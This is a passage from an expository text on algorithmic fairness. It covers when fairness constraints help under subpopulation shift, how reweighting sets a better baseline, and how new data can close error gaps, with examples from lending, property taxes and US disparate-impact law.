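Maity, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020), in *Does enforcing fairness mitigate biases caused by subpopulation shift?*, call the pair of losses a risk profile. Each classifier is a point on a chart with the loss in A on the horizontal axis and the loss in B on the vertical axis. If the lender may also choose between classifiers at random, the points fill a convex region, and the efficient classifiers lie on its lower left edge. The classifier with the lowest overall loss is where a straight line, moved in from the lower left, first touches the region. The group shares set the line's slope. When B is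 a small share of the data, the line is nearly vertical and touches the region close to the point where the loss in A is lowest, almost regardless of the loss in B. A subpopulation shift changes the slope of the line but not the positions of the points.

Risk parity requires equal average loss in the two groups, R_A(h) = R_B(h). Classifiers that satisfy it lie on the diagonal of the chart. When the loss counts errors, risk parity is the accuracy parity that Zhao and Gordon discuss.

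Suppose ordinary training gives losses R_A and R_B, with B's the higher, and the best model under risk parity has a loss of R_F in both groups. Theorem 3.2 of Maity and colleagues states that enforcing parity does not improve overall performance in use, and usually harms it, when A's share of that population satisfies

1 − r ≥ (R_B − R_F) / (R_B − R_A)

Below that share, parity helps. The proof compares the two models' overall losses as B's share grows from 0 to 1. The ordinary model's loss rises linearly from R_A to R_B, while the parity model's loss stays at R_F.

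If the ordinary model has a loss of 0.10 in group A and 0.30 in group B, and parity gives a loss of 0.18 in both, the overall losses are equal when A makes up 60% of the population (0.12/0.20). If A makes up 80%, parity raises the overall loss from 0.14 to 0.18. If A makes up half, parity lowers it from 0.20 to 0.18.

The ordinary model has the lowest possible loss on the training data, so in this example A must make up at least 60% of that data. Parity can therefore help only if B's share is larger in use than in training, and a slight increase may not be enough.

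The formula also assumes that the model does worse on the smaller group, which isn't always true. Adult is a widely used dataset of US census records for predicting who earns more than $50,000. *Retiring Adult* (2021) reports that a standard logistic regression correctly classifies 85% of the people in it and 92.7% of the women, who are the smaller group. When the model does better on the smaller group, the inequality reverses, and parity can help only if the larger group's share rises.

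### Which shifts a fairness rule can undo

A model trained under a fairness rule can outperform the ordinary model without being the best model for the population in use. Maity and colleagues study when training under the rule does produce the best model. They assume that the region of loss profiles is convex, that each group's losses are the same in training and in use, and that the best model for the population in use already satisfies the fairness rule.

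Under risk parity, these assumptions are enough for training with the constraint to find the best model for the population in use, however large the shift. A model with loss c in both groups has an overall loss of c whatever the groups' shares, so the fair models rank in the same order in training as in use.

Equalized odds is harder to satisfy and gives a weaker guarantee. For this case, Maity and colleagues let the data's composition vary by group and label together, which also covers under-representation bias. If a fair model has error rate c₁ among positives and c₀ among negatives in both groups, its overall error is

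q · c₁ + (1 − q) · c₀

where q is the share of positives in the whole population. The groups' shares have dropped out, but q remains.

The shift therefore has two parts. The constraint cancels any change in the groups' shares among the positives, or among the negatives, however large. It does nothing about a change in q, which is harmless only if it is too small to change which model is best. Theorem 4.3 makes this exact. Let P′ list the share of each combination of group and label in the training data. The constraint recovers the best model in use if and only if

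P′ = Q + D

where Q is a set of weights under which that model would be best even without the constraint, and D is a change that adds nothing to the loss of any fair model. (This is a rearrangement of the condition in the paper.)

If the groups' base rates differ, changing only their shares of the population changes the overall base rate, q. With the lender's base rates of 67.5% and 45%, raising B from 10% to 50% of the population lowers q from 65.3% to 56.3%. Because q changes, equalized odds may not recover the best model.

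A fairness rule can also do harm when the best model in use is fair. Maity and colleagues show this with a triangular region of loss profiles, and Blum and Stangl's population provides an example. With 200 people in A and 900 in B, removing two thirds of B's positives from the training data lowers q from 50% to 31%. Unconstrained ERM then refuses everyone in B and has a true error of 47%. Under equalized odds, the model with the fewest training errors refuses everyone in both groups and has a true error of 50%. The best model satisfies equalized odds and has an error of 33.3%, but training under the constraint doesn't select it.

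### Gains on balanced populations

Maity and colleagues tested equalized odds on simulated data with two features and two groups. Each combination of group and label made up a quarter of the population in use. In training, group B's share ranged from 2% to 50%, but half of all labels were always positive, so the theory predicts full recovery. Over 100 runs, the fair model's accuracy in use hardly changed with B's share and was consistently higher than the ordinary model's whenever the shares differed. When B was 2% of the training data, the ordinary model misclassified one whole combination of group and label, and its accuracy was close to 75%. In an example where B was 20% of the training data, the fair model was 3% more accurate in use and 1% less accurate on data with the training shares.

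They then split the COMPAS defendants into four groups by sex and race, trained on the original shares, and tested both on those shares and on a population with equal shares. They repeated the exercise on Adult. Accuracy over 100 runs was as follows:

| Dataset and test population | Ordinary model | Equalized odds |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, equal shares | 63.4% | 65.2% |
| COMPAS, training shares | 66.8% | 66.0% |
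| Adult, equal shares | 84.8% | 85.2% |
| Adult, training shares | 84.7% | 84.3% |

The ranking reverses on both datasets, as the theory predicts, though the differences on Adult are only 0.4 points, about as large as the spread between runs. The researchers knew the equal-share populations' shares in advance because they built those populations themselves, but they never reweighted the ordinary model to match those shares.

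### A better baseline

Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness*, argue that this kind of comparison can credit fairness with a gain that comes from correcting the shares. Return to the example with a turning point of 60%, and suppose there is a third efficient model with losses of 0.13 in A and 0.21 in B. The overall losses are:

| B's share in use | Ordinary model | Third model | Parity model |
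|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.140 | 0.146 | 0.180 |
| 40% | 0.180 | 0.162 | 0.180 |
| 50% | 0.200 | 0.170 | 0.180 |
| 70% | 0.240 | 0.186 | 0.180 |

A lender that trained with B at 10% and will use the model where B is half the population can weight its training data to match the new shares, if it knows them. It would then choose the third model, and parity would add 0.01 to the loss. Without the weighting, parity seems to improve the loss by 0.02. With unlimited data and correct weights, no fair model from the same family can have a lower loss than the model chosen with weighting, by the subset argument.

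Asiaee and Aryan split the observed gap between a fair model and an ordinary one into three terms:

loss of fair model − loss of ordinary model = estimation gap + price of fairness + baseline term

All losses are measured on the population where the models are used. The estimation gap is the fair model's loss minus that of the best fair model. The baseline term is the loss of the best model in the family minus that of the ordinary model. In the example, the three terms are 0, 0.01 and −0.03. They add up to a change in loss of −0.02, which is the apparent gain of 0.02.

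They write that the baseline term can be negative when the ordinary model has trained on the wrong shares. The term can never be positive if the reference model is the best in its family, though their proofs use a reference model that minimizes the loss plus a penalty on complexity, which may not be quite the best. The term is also negative whenever a small sample makes the ordinary model worse than the reference model, even if the shares are right. An apparent gain from fairness therefore shows that the baseline fell short, but not that wrong shares were the reason.

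### How much to correct the shares

With limited data, matching the groups' shares in training to their shares in use can make a model worse. Suppose 50 of 1,000 training cases come from B, and the lender wants B to count for half of the total weight. Each member of B must then count 19 times as much as each member of A, so the model fits the peculiarities of 50 people. By a standard measure, the weighted sample is equivalent to only about 190 equally weighted cases.

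Asiaee and Aryan give B a weight λ in training, where λ = r′ is ordinary ERM and λ = r is full correction. Under regularity assumptions about the loss, they bound the model's expected excess loss in use by

C₁ · (λ − r)² + C₂ · [λ²/n_B + (1 − λ)²/n_A]

where n_A and n_B are the numbers of training cases. The first part is the bias from using the wrong shares, and the second is the error from relying on few people. The weight that minimizes the bound lies between the two shares:

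λ* = (1 − γ) · r + γ · r′

This is called shrinkage because it pulls the correction back towards the training shares. The amount of shrinkage, γ, lies between 0 and 1. It is larger when B has few cases or when the groups need similar models, and it falls towards zero as both samples grow. If the same model is best for both groups, there is no bias to correct and ordinary ERM is the best choice.

The idea comes from earlier work that Asiaee and Aryan credit. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing importance weighting in the presence of sub-population shifts*, derived a formula of the same form for a linear regression in which the groups differ only in their average outcome. In that setting γ = k/(1 + k), with

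k = σ²(d + 1) / [n · D² · r′(1 − r′)]

where σ² is the variance of the noise, d the number of features and D the difference between the groups' averages. With σ² = D = 1, 50 features, B at 10% of the training data and 50% of the population in use, the best weight for B is about 36% for 1,000 cases and 48% for 10,000.

Asiaee and Aryan propose that researchers state the population they care about, correct the baseline's weights by this method, and only then measure how much a fairness rule reduces accuracy. Since C₁ and C₂ are usually unknown, they choose γ by cross-validation, trying values from 0 to 1 and keeping the one with the lowest loss on held-out data weighted to match the target shares.

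### Results after correction

In a synthetic test, group B made up 10% of the 2,000 training cases but half of the cases in use, and the two groups followed different labelling rules. The best weight for group B was about 30%. Over 20 runs, the average log loss, a measure that penalizes confident mistakes, was 0.542 with shrinkage, 0.551 with no correction and 0.556 with full correction. Full correction was worse than none, as the theory allows, but the differences are small compared with the spread between runs, which was about 0.04.

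Asiaee and Aryan again set group B's share at 10% in training and 50% in use on two real datasets, with women as group B in Adult and black defendants as group B in COMPAS. Shrinkage raised accuracy from 82.8% to 83.1% on Adult and from 65.2% to 66.8% on COMPAS. Requiring the corrected Adult model to satisfy demographic parity lowered its accuracy to 78.5%, a loss of 4.6 points that they call the true price of parity on these data.

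That figure is too high. *Strong statistical parity through fair synthetic data* (2023) reports that 30% of the men and 11% of the women in the Adult dataset earn more than $50,000. On a test population that is half women, a classifier that always answers "no" would therefore be right about 79.5% of the time, and it satisfies demographic parity exactly. Requiring demographic parity thus lowers accuracy by at most about 3.6 points. Training with the fairness penalty in the experiment did not find even this trivial solution.

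Their direct demonstration of a false gain has a more serious problem. They trained on 1,000 Adult cases with B at 5%, and tested with B at half:

| Model | Accuracy in use |
|---|---|
| Ordinary ERM | 74.8% |
| Demographic parity, uncorrected shares | 76.2% |
| Shrinkage, no fairness rule | 77.5% |

Parity appears to raise accuracy by 1.4 points compared with the ordinary model and lower it by 1.3 compared with the corrected one. But all three models are less accurate than always answering "no". In another of their experiments, with the same number of cases and B at only 1%, ordinary ERM scored 82.3%. It is hard to see why a milder mismatch would make it 7.5 points worse. The 1.3-point drop also comes from comparing an uncorrected fair model with a corrected ordinary one, so it combines the effect of parity with the effect of the fair model's wrong weights.

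Correction can achieve little when B is almost absent from the training data, as the experiment with B at 1% shows. With 500 training cases, five of them women, shrinkage scored 82.3%, ordinary ERM 82.1% and full correction 81.3%. With 200 cases, two of them women, ordinary ERM scored slightly higher than shrinkage.

A comparison with a badly weighted baseline cannot isolate the effect of a fairness rule, whatever the results of these experiments. It is still unclear how much of the gain reported by Maity and colleagues would remain with a better baseline. Reweighting added 1.6 points on COMPAS, close to the 1.8 they found with equalized odds, but the two studies used different groups, features and shares.

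### When the target shares are unknown

A lender that knows the groups' shares in its new market can correct for them directly. If it doesn't know them, it can still limit how high its overall loss could go. The overall loss is an average of the two groups' losses, weighted by their shares, so its highest possible value is the loss of the worse-off group. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) uses this fact to train models for unknown shares by minimizing the worst group's loss.

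In the example above, that loss is 0.30 for the ordinary model, 0.21 for the third model and 0.18 for the parity model. Parity gives the best guarantee here, and Martinez and colleagues prove that it does so whenever an efficient model has equal losses in all groups. If no efficient model has equal losses, enforcing equality only adds harm. In the earlier example where no classifier could get B's error below 26%, risk parity would raise A's error from 10% to 26% without helping B, so it would lower accuracy for any mix of the groups that included A.

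Even rough knowledge of the shares can make parity unnecessary. The third model has a lower loss than the parity model when B is less than 62.5% of the population, so a lender that is sure B will stay below that share should prefer the third model.

Recent models still have trouble when the groups' shares in use are unknown. Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, studied TabPFN, a pretrained model that makes predictions for a new table by comparing each case with the table's labelled rows. In a simulation with four groups, two of which made up 90% of the training data, its accuracy averaged about 66% across the groups but was about 31% in the worst group. They then retrained 0.016% of its parameters for the worst case, using groups estimated by clustering. For cases from the small groups,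 the typical weight on rows from their own group rose from 0.23 to 0.56. Across five benchmarks, the retraining substantially improved worst-group accuracy on average without using true group labels.

Other methods protect the acceptance rate instead of accuracy. If a model accepts 80% of A and 40% of B, its overall acceptance rate falls from 80% to 40% as B's share grows from 0% to 100%. Under demographic parity, the rate would stay the same. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, use this link between parity and a stable rate to keep the rate near a chosen level without knowing the shares in use. They trained on income data from California and tested on 11 other states, where their method kept the rate closer to that level than the alternatives did. On Adult, however, their method lost more accuracy than the alternatives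 when it had to come close to demographic parity.

All these remedies for changed shares assume that the distribution within each group stays the same. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, examined natural shifts in five tabular datasets and found that changes in the label given the features were the most common kind. A change in shares can cause such a shift if the features leave out the group, as with the applicants whose repayment probability fell from 0.57 to 0.45. But if people within a group start to repay less often, correcting the shares does not fix the model.

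Changes within groups affect some fairness rules more than others. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) covers the case where groups' base rates change but the distribution of features among each group's positives and negatives stays the same. A classifier that satisfied equalized odds before the change still does, but one that satisfied demographic parity may not. For example, a classifier that accepts 80% of positives and 20% of negatives in both group A and group B satisfies parity when both base rates are 50%. If B's base rate falls to 30%, the classifier still satisfies equalized odds, but it now accepts 38% of B and 50% of A.

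## When better data helps the group that is predicted worst

Correcting the groups' shares makes better use of data the lender already has. New data can do more, because it can change what any classifier can achieve. A lender that acquires a new feature can still use every classifier it had before by ignoring the feature. With unlimited data, the best accuracy at each level of fairness therefore cannot fall, so the Pareto frontier moves outward or stays where it is.

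The earlier example with equal base rates shows how far it can move. Half of A has s(x) = 0.9 and half has 0.1, while 60% of B has 0.7 and 40% has 0.2. Suppose the lender now obtains rent records for B. Three quarters of the applicants at 0.7 and one eighth of those at 0.2 turn out to have a 90% chance of repaying, and everyone else in B has a 10% chance. Group B then looks exactly like group A:

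| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Highest possible accuracy | 82% | 90% |
| Gap in error rates under that classifier | 16 points | 0 |
| Highest accuracy under equalized odds | 74% | 90% |

Rent records work this well because the lender's existing features weren't informative enough about B. If B's error were higher because the lender had too few cases from B or used too simple a model, another feature might not help.

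### Noise, bias and variance

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, separate these causes. They imagine training the same algorithm on many random samples of the same size, and split its average error rate in each group into three parts:

error = noise + bias + variance

Noise is the error that even the Bayes-optimal classifier makes because the features are limited. Bias arises where the decision the algorithm reaches with most training sets differs from the Bayes-optimal one. Variance arises where the decision changes from one training set to another.

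Take an applicant with s(x) = 0.8, whom the Bayes-optimal classifier accepts with a 20% chance of error. If the algorithm accepts this person after 90% of samples and refuses them after the other 10%, the expected error is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26. There is no bias, because the usual decision is the best one, but variance has raised the error by six points. (In the exact formula for yes-or-no decisions, the noise and variance terms carry weights, because a model that departs from the best decision is sometimes right by luck.)

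Theorem 1 of Chen and colleagues applies the split to the gap between groups:

gap = |(noise_A − noise_B) + (bias_A − bias_B) + (variance_A − variance_B)|

The same form holds for gaps in false positive rates, false negative rates and, in regression, mean squared error. Each part has its own remedy:

| Part that differs between groups | Usual reason | What can reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | The features reveal less about the label in one group | New features |
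| Bias | The model is too simple to fit both groups | A richer model |
| Variance | One group has fewer or more varied cases, and the model is flexible | More rows |

Reducing one part of the error can increase another. Richer models and extra features tend to raise variance, so they may need more rows of data to improve predictions. Differences between groups can also offset each other. If noise is 4 points higher in B and bias is 3 points higher in A, the gap in error is only 1 point. A richer model that removed the bias would improve predictions for A but widen the gap to 4 points.

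Chen and colleagues show that when noise differs between the groups, no model can have equal expected error rates unless it gains new information or adds bias or variance. Most fairness methods add bias or variance, as when equalized odds raised A's error from 10% to 26% in the example above. They think this makes sense only if the model is already close to Bayes-optimal and nobody can measure further useful features. They leave biased labels out of their analysis, so better data in their sense will not correct labels like those of the prejudiced loan officers.

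### What more rows can do

As the number n of training cases from a group grows, the group's error tends to follow a curve of the form

error(n) = α · n^(−β) + δ

The first term shrinks with more rows. The second, δ, is the noise plus any remaining bias, and adding rows does not remove it. Fitting a curve for each group therefore estimates how much of the gap more data would close.

Chen and colleagues did this for a random forest trained on the Adult income data, averaging over 50 trials. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 training cases cut the gap in false negative rates between men and women by 40%. With the full data, the model missed 44.8% of the high-earning women and 38.8% of the high-earning men, and the curves suggest that unlimited data would shrink this gap from 6 points to about 4. The false positive rates were 3.3% for women and 11.1% for men, and that gap would stay at about 8 points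 however much data was added.

To find out where new features might help, the researchers looked for groups in which the model's error rates for men and women differed unusually widely. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41.2% of high-earning women and 15.7% of high-earning men, compared with 54.3% and 46.1% in other occupations. The researchers suggest that the features explain managers' pay better for men than for women, and that finer job categories might narrow the gap.

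They found similar pockets when they used clinical notes to predict deaths among 25,879 intensive care patients. Error rates for cancer patients ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups. White patients were by far the largest group but did not have the most accurate predictions, so sample size cannot be the whole explanation. In a third task, predicting ratings from the text of book reviews, the curves suggested that more reviews of books by the less represented gender could close the gap entirely.

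Chen and colleagues drew these curves by training on subsets of data they already had, so the added data came from the same population. A hospital that already uses all its own records has to get more from elsewhere. Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) found in *The Data Addition Dilemma* that adding data from dissimilar sources can lower overall accuracy and accuracy in the worst-served group.

Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, used intensive care records from 12 American hospitals. They trained a model on 1,000 patients from one hospital, then added 1,000 from another. The best choice of second hospital raised accuracy for Black patients by 4.2% on average, and the worst lowered it by 4.1%. At one hospital, every addition improved accuracy overall and for white and Black patients, but nearly every addition reduced it for patients of other ethnicities.

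Tan and colleagues could not find a simple way to pick the right source of new data. Neither the share or number of patients from the target group nor the similarity between the hospitals predicted how that group's accuracy would change. Some of the changes may be due to chance, since a test set of 400 at one of these hospitals would include only about 18 Black patients. The best guide was whether the new data moved the model's rate of positive predictions for a group closer to the group's true rate of positives. But a hospital needs labelled cases from the group to check this, and it could use those cases to measure accuracy directly.

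### Whether a fairness constraint reduces variance

Variance might also fall without new data. Practitioners often add a penalty, called a regularizer, to stop a model from fitting random noise in its training data. Islam, Pan and Foulds (2021) point out in *Can We Obtain Fairness For Free?* that a fairness penalty has the same mathematical form, so it too could reduce overfitting and make a model more accurate on new cases.

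Islam and colleagues tested the idea on four datasets and found that some neural networks trained for fairness were at least as accurate as the best ordinary network. This does not show that regularization was the reason, because their full search tried 960 settings for each fair method and only 96 for the ordinary one. They say the cause could also be that equally accurate models can differ in fairness.

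*Equitable Allocation of Healthcare Resources with Fair Cox Models* (2020) provides more direct evidence, from models that predict the time until an event such as death. On both datasets, the ordinary model was best on the training data by every measure, but fair models usually did better on the test data. The difference between training and test performance also shrank, as expected if variance fell. A standard regularizer might have produced the same gain without the fairness rule.

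Other results point the opposite way. Agrawal, Pfisterer and colleagues (2020), in *Debiasing classifiers*, tested three methods that reweight the training data or alter finished predictions. These generally failed to reach perfect fairness on new data and sometimes made fairness worse. Agrawal and colleagues attribute this to increased variance caused by the fairness constraint. For example, if a sample includes 50 members of B and the classifier accepts about half of them, the acceptance rate has a standard error of 7 percentage points. A method that equalizes the groups' rates exactly in the sample is therefore partly correcting for chance differences.

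A fairness penalty can fail when the model is very flexible. A neural network can fit its training data so closely that it makes almost no errors in either group, which leaves almost no difference in errors to penalize. *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks* (2021) reports that networks trained with such penalties can be less fair on test data than networks trained without them. *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2025) found on COMPAS that fairness on the training data carried over poorly to new cases, especially when the sample was small.

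The idea has firmer support when the true labels are known to satisfy the fairness rule. *Fairness constraints can help exact inference in structured prediction* (2020) studies labelling all the points of a network at once. If the true labels satisfy a form of demographic parity, requiring it can raise the chance of recovering them exactly, because the constraint adds correct information that the data alone would leave uncertain. For ordinary classifiers, researchers have shown that a fairness rule sometimes coincides with less overfitting, but not that it generally reduces variance.

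### A second exam for group B

Noise is the part that only new features can reduce, and Theorem 3 of Dutta and colleagues says exactly when a feature increases separability, their measure of how well the features tell positives from negatives within a group. If x′ is a new feature for group B and C is separability, then

C(x, x′) > C(x) if and only if I(X′; Y | X, B) > 0

The right-hand side is the conditional mutual information between the new feature and the label. It is positive when the new feature gives information about the label among members of B who have the same values for the existing features. Monthly salary adds no information if the lender already knows annual salary. The same is true of a postcode that predicts repayment only because it tracks an income the lender has on file. A feature that adds no information leaves separability unchanged, and no feature can lower it.

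Dutta and colleagues return to their exam example, where B's negatives and positives have mean scores of 1 and 4. They give group B a second exam, on which negatives average 1 and positives average 2. The scores again have a standard deviation of 1 and, given the label, are independent of the first exam. The squared distance between B's classes rises from 9 to 9 + 1 = 10, so separability rises from 9/8 to 10/8. The table converts this to error rates. Its last two rows leave A's decisions unchanged and make the classifier miss 2.3% of positives in B, as it does in A:

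| Group B | One exam | Two exams |
|---|---|---|
| Separability | 1.125 | 1.25 |
| Lowest possible error | 6.7% | 5.7% |
| False positive rate under equal opportunity | 15.9% | 12.3% |
| Error under equal opportunity | 9.1% | 7.3% |

Dutta and colleagues report the last improvement as a rise from 0.5 to 0.68 in an exponent that bounds the error. Both of B's error rates fall, and equal opportunity now lowers B's accuracy by 1.6 points instead of 2.4. Some trade-off remains because A's separability is 2. Removing it would require the second exam to separate B's classes by about 2.6 points instead of 1.

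The theorem assumes that the lender knows the distributions exactly, as if it had unlimited data. With only a few hundred cases from B, a weak feature could easily add more error through variance than it removes by reducing noise.

### Property taxes in the United States

Smith and colleagues used their 26 million home sales to test the effect of better data. Their task is regression, and fairness here is between owners of cheap and expensive homes, not between social groups.

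Poor data can cause this kind of unfairness directly. Suppose half the homes in a county are worth $100,000 and half $300,000, and the assessor cannot tell them apart. The best guess for every home is $200,000, so owners of cheap homes pay tax on 200% of their homes' value and owners of expensive homes on about 67%. If better data moved the guesses to $150,000 and $250,000, those figures would become 150% and about 83%, and the assessments would be both more accurate and fairer.

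Accuracy and fairness do not have to improve together. For one pair of measures, Smith and colleagues show that if two models have the same average prediction, the more accurate one is less fair only if the variance of its predictions across homes falls by more than its mean squared error does. New information usually spreads predictions out, as in the example, so it tends to improve both.

In their first experiment, they trained two linear models for each county on past sales and tested them on the most recent year. One used three property characteristics, such as floor area and year built, and the other used up to 12 more. In the second experiment, they started from the county's existing assessments and added Census data on each neighbourhood, such as income and education but not race. This experiment left out states that cap the growth of assessments. The counts are of counties:

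| Information added | Tested | Both measures changed significantly | Both improved | Trade-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property characteristics | 2,059 | 908 | 907 | 1 |
| Census data | 1,619 | 238 | 229 | 9 |

These results are strong evidence that accuracy and fairness move together in this setting, but weaker evidence that better data will help a particular county, because most counties had no significant change in both measures. The Census data lowered average assessments in neighbourhoods where more than about 30% of residents are Black, though Smith and colleagues had no data on individual owners' race.

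Property tax appeals can make assessments more accurate but less fair. Suppose a $100,000 home and a $500,000 home are both assessed 20% too high, so their owners pay in proportion to value. If only the owner of the expensive home appeals and wins, the average percentage error halves, but the owner of the cheaper home now pays a higher rate than the other owner. In Cook County, Illinois, owners of homes in the top fifth by price appealed four times as often as those in the bottom fifth between 2021 and 2023. Appeals bring in better information, but mostly about the homes of people who can afford to contest their bills.

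Smith and colleagues caution that trade-offs may be more common with other models or starting points, particularly where assessors already work near the frontier. Few seem to do so, since only 16% of assessors' offices in a 2019 survey used automated valuation models. Sale prices may also be biased, because homes in mostly Black neighbourhoods can sell for less than similar homes elsewhere. Smith and colleagues add that their findings do not refute the trade-offs others have found in classification. Their measure of fairness compares predictions with actual prices, so perfectly accurate predictions would also be perfectly fair, whereas such predictions could still violate demographic parity.

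### Who bears the cost of collection

Chen and colleagues argue that an organization can often make its predictions fairer by investing in data instead of giving up accuracy. Cooper and Abrams object that collecting more data also burdens the people it describes. They argue that data collection is often a form of surveillance, and that groups such as Black Americans, Muslims and immigrants in the United States already face more surveillance than others. Gathering extra features only from a disadvantaged group makes its members give up more privacy to fix a problem they did not cause.

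Answering the same question can also put one person at more risk than another. Cooper and Abrams criticize earlier work for treating each feature as equally burdensome for everyone to disclose. Disclosing gender identity, for example, exposes transgender people to discrimination that others do not risk. They recommend treating surveillance as an explicit constraint and asking how much of it is tolerable for a given gain in fairness. The answer may be none, or a few informative features instead of many weak ones.

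Dutta and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They are considering people who willingly seek something from an institution, such as job applicants who would rather have an interview than be rejected on a résumé. They add that an institution can collect the new features from every group. This is a reasonable answer for an interview or a medical test. It is less convincing for a loan applicant who must hand over bank records or go without credit, because consent under that pressure means little. The property tax study mostly avoids the problem because its Census data are already public and describe neighbourhoods instead of individuals.

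Collecting a feature from everyone spreads the burden, but it may help the better-served group more. Suppose both groups take the second exam. If it separates positives from negatives by one point in each group, the lowest possible error falls from 2.3% to 2.0% in A and from 6.7% to 5.7% in B, so the gap narrows from 4.4 points to 3.7. But if it separates A's classes by three points and B's by only one, A's error falls to 0.6% and the gap widens to 5.1 points, even though predictions improve for both groups. This could happen with credit histories if people in A have longer ones. Theorem 3 applies to one group at a time, so it can't be used to predict whether the gap will widen. Chen and colleagues advise estimating the value of new features before collecting them on a large scale, and a pilot that measures the change in error for each group separately would reveal a widening gap.

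## When equally accurate models differ in fairness

A lender may also be able to make fairer decisions without collecting new data. Many models usually fit its existing data about equally well, and those models can disagree about who gets a loan. Researchers call this model multiplicity. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) takes its definition from Black, Raghavan and Barocas, who in 2022 described models that are equally accurate at a task but differ internally. If the models' predictions also differ, their fairness can too.

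Suppose a lender tests two models on 200 past applicants, 100 from each group, and half of each group repaid. One model relies mainly on the length of people's credit history and the other on their rent payments:

| | Credit-history model | Rent model |
|---|---|---|
| Repayers refused in A | 2 | 5 |
| Defaulters accepted in A | 8 | 5 |
| Repayers refused in B | 8 | 5 |
| Defaulters accepted in B | 2 | 5 |
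| Total errors | 20 | 20 |
| Acceptance rates in A and B | 56% and 44% | 50% and 50% |
| Share of repayers accepted in A and B | 96% and 84% | 90% and 90% |

Both models classify 90% of each group correctly. But the rent model satisfies demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds on these data, and the credit-history model satisfies none of them. A lender choosing on accuracy alone would have no reason to prefer either model.

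This is consistent with the subset argument, which compares the best fair model with the best model overall. Most models in use are less accurate than the Bayes-optimal classifier, and they can make different avoidable mistakes. Even near the optimum, some decisions hardly affect accuracy. Reversing a decision about someone with s(x) = 0.52 adds only 0.04 expected errors, so reversing 100 such decisions among 1,000 applicants lowers accuracy by 0.4 percentage points. A test on those 1,000 people could not reliably detect the loss, because when two models disagree about 100 of them, chance typically shifts the difference in their error counts by about 10, or one percentage point.

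The error rate limits multiplicity. When two models disagree about a person, exactly one of them is wrong, so two models with error rate e can disagree about at most a fraction 2e of the population. That is 20% of applicants at an error rate of 10%, and 2% at an error rate of 1%.

A change that does not reduce accuracy can still harm individuals. The rent model refuses three more people in A who would have repaid. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) reviews the worry that an arbitrary choice of model decides such cases. It considers some arbitrariness acceptable in hiring, where people can apply to many companies, and more serious where they have no equivalent opportunity elsewhere.

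### Less discriminatory alternatives

Multiplicity matters in US law because of disparate impact, the doctrine that a policy can be unlawful if it harms one group more than another, even unintentionally. Auerbach, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms*, describe a typical case as the law stood in January 2025. It begins with evidence that a policy disproportionately harms a protected group. The organization can reply that the policy is necessary for a legitimate business interest, but the policy is still not permissible if an alternative would serve the same interest with less disparity.

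Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, define a less discriminatory alternative to a predictive model as one that can reasonably be projected to be at least as accurate and to have a significantly smaller gap in acceptance rates between groups. They require a projection because good measured results are too easy to produce. For example, a rule could accept only the people who repaid in the development data, then accept everyone who applied after launch. It would have perfect accuracy on the first dataset and no gap on the second, but be useless for lending.

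Developers usually detect this kind of memorizing by testing a model on data they held back from training. Laufer and colleagues point out that a court has no such data, and that after launch a lender learns about repayment only from the people it accepted. A court would therefore have to judge whether the proposed model is likely to work on new applicants, for example by asking how much more complex it is than the original.

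Another difficulty is that two models may look identical during development but differ after launch, so a plaintiff could later point to the better one even though the firm had no way to identify it. Laufer and colleagues would judge a firm's past conduct on the data it had at the time. They think the most accurate projections for deciding what it should do next use all the data.

They also examine the defence that accuracy makes a disparity unavoidable. Their Theorem 1 gives the highest performance that is compatible with equal acceptance rates, measuring performance as the true positive rate minus λ times the false positive rate. If λ is chosen to match plain accuracy, the limit becomes

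1 − min(r, 1 − r) · (p_A − p_B)

where p_A and p_B are the base rates. A classifier with no gap and at least the original's accuracy exists exactly when the original's accuracy is no higher than this limit.

For the lender with 600 applicants in A and 400 in B, the limit is 91%, the accuracy it could reach under demographic parity if it could foresee every repayment. Its model is 80.5% accurate, so by the theorem an equally accurate model with no gap exists. But using only the features it has, the lender could reach at most 72.5% accuracy under parity. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonable model may not be able to reach the points their theorem allows. The theorem shows that different base rates alone don't force a disparity on a moderately accurate model, but not that a particular firm has an alternative. This lender has none, because its model is already Bayes-optimal.

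A firm might also argue that finding a less discriminatory model is too hard. Laufer and colleagues prove that deciding whether any such model exists is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Their proof relates the task to deciding whether some of a list of whole numbers add up to an exact target. But they show that a firm with full information can efficiently come as close as it likes to the least discriminatory model. If the law requires an alternative to be better by some minimum amount, firms therefore can't rely much on the hardness result.

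A simple search can work in practice. Laufer and colleagues trained up to 100 random forests on random samples of the Adult training data and picked the one with the smallest gap on a separate evaluation set. As the number of candidates grew, the chosen model's gap on a third set of data shrank on average, with no loss of performance. But the search became less likely to find the fairest candidate, because there were more models to confuse it with.

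### Four public programs

The most detailed evidence that fairness can cost almost no accuracy in practice comes from Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*. They studied programs that can help only a limited number of people, schools or properties:

| Program | What the model predicts | Capacity | Groups compared |
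|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach, Johnson County, Kansas | A jail booking within a year | 500 people | White and non-white people |
| Housing inspections, San Jose, California | A serious safety violation | Some of over 4,500 properties | Higher- and lower-income areas |
| Student support, San Salvador | Dropping out of school | 10,000 of about 300,000 students | Students too old for their grade and others |
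| School crowdfunding, United States | A project that misses its funding goal | 1,000 projects | Schools with more and less poverty |

The first three grew out of work with government agencies. For the fourth, the researchers imagined a program of the same kind and used public data from DonorsChoose, a charity that funds classroom projects.

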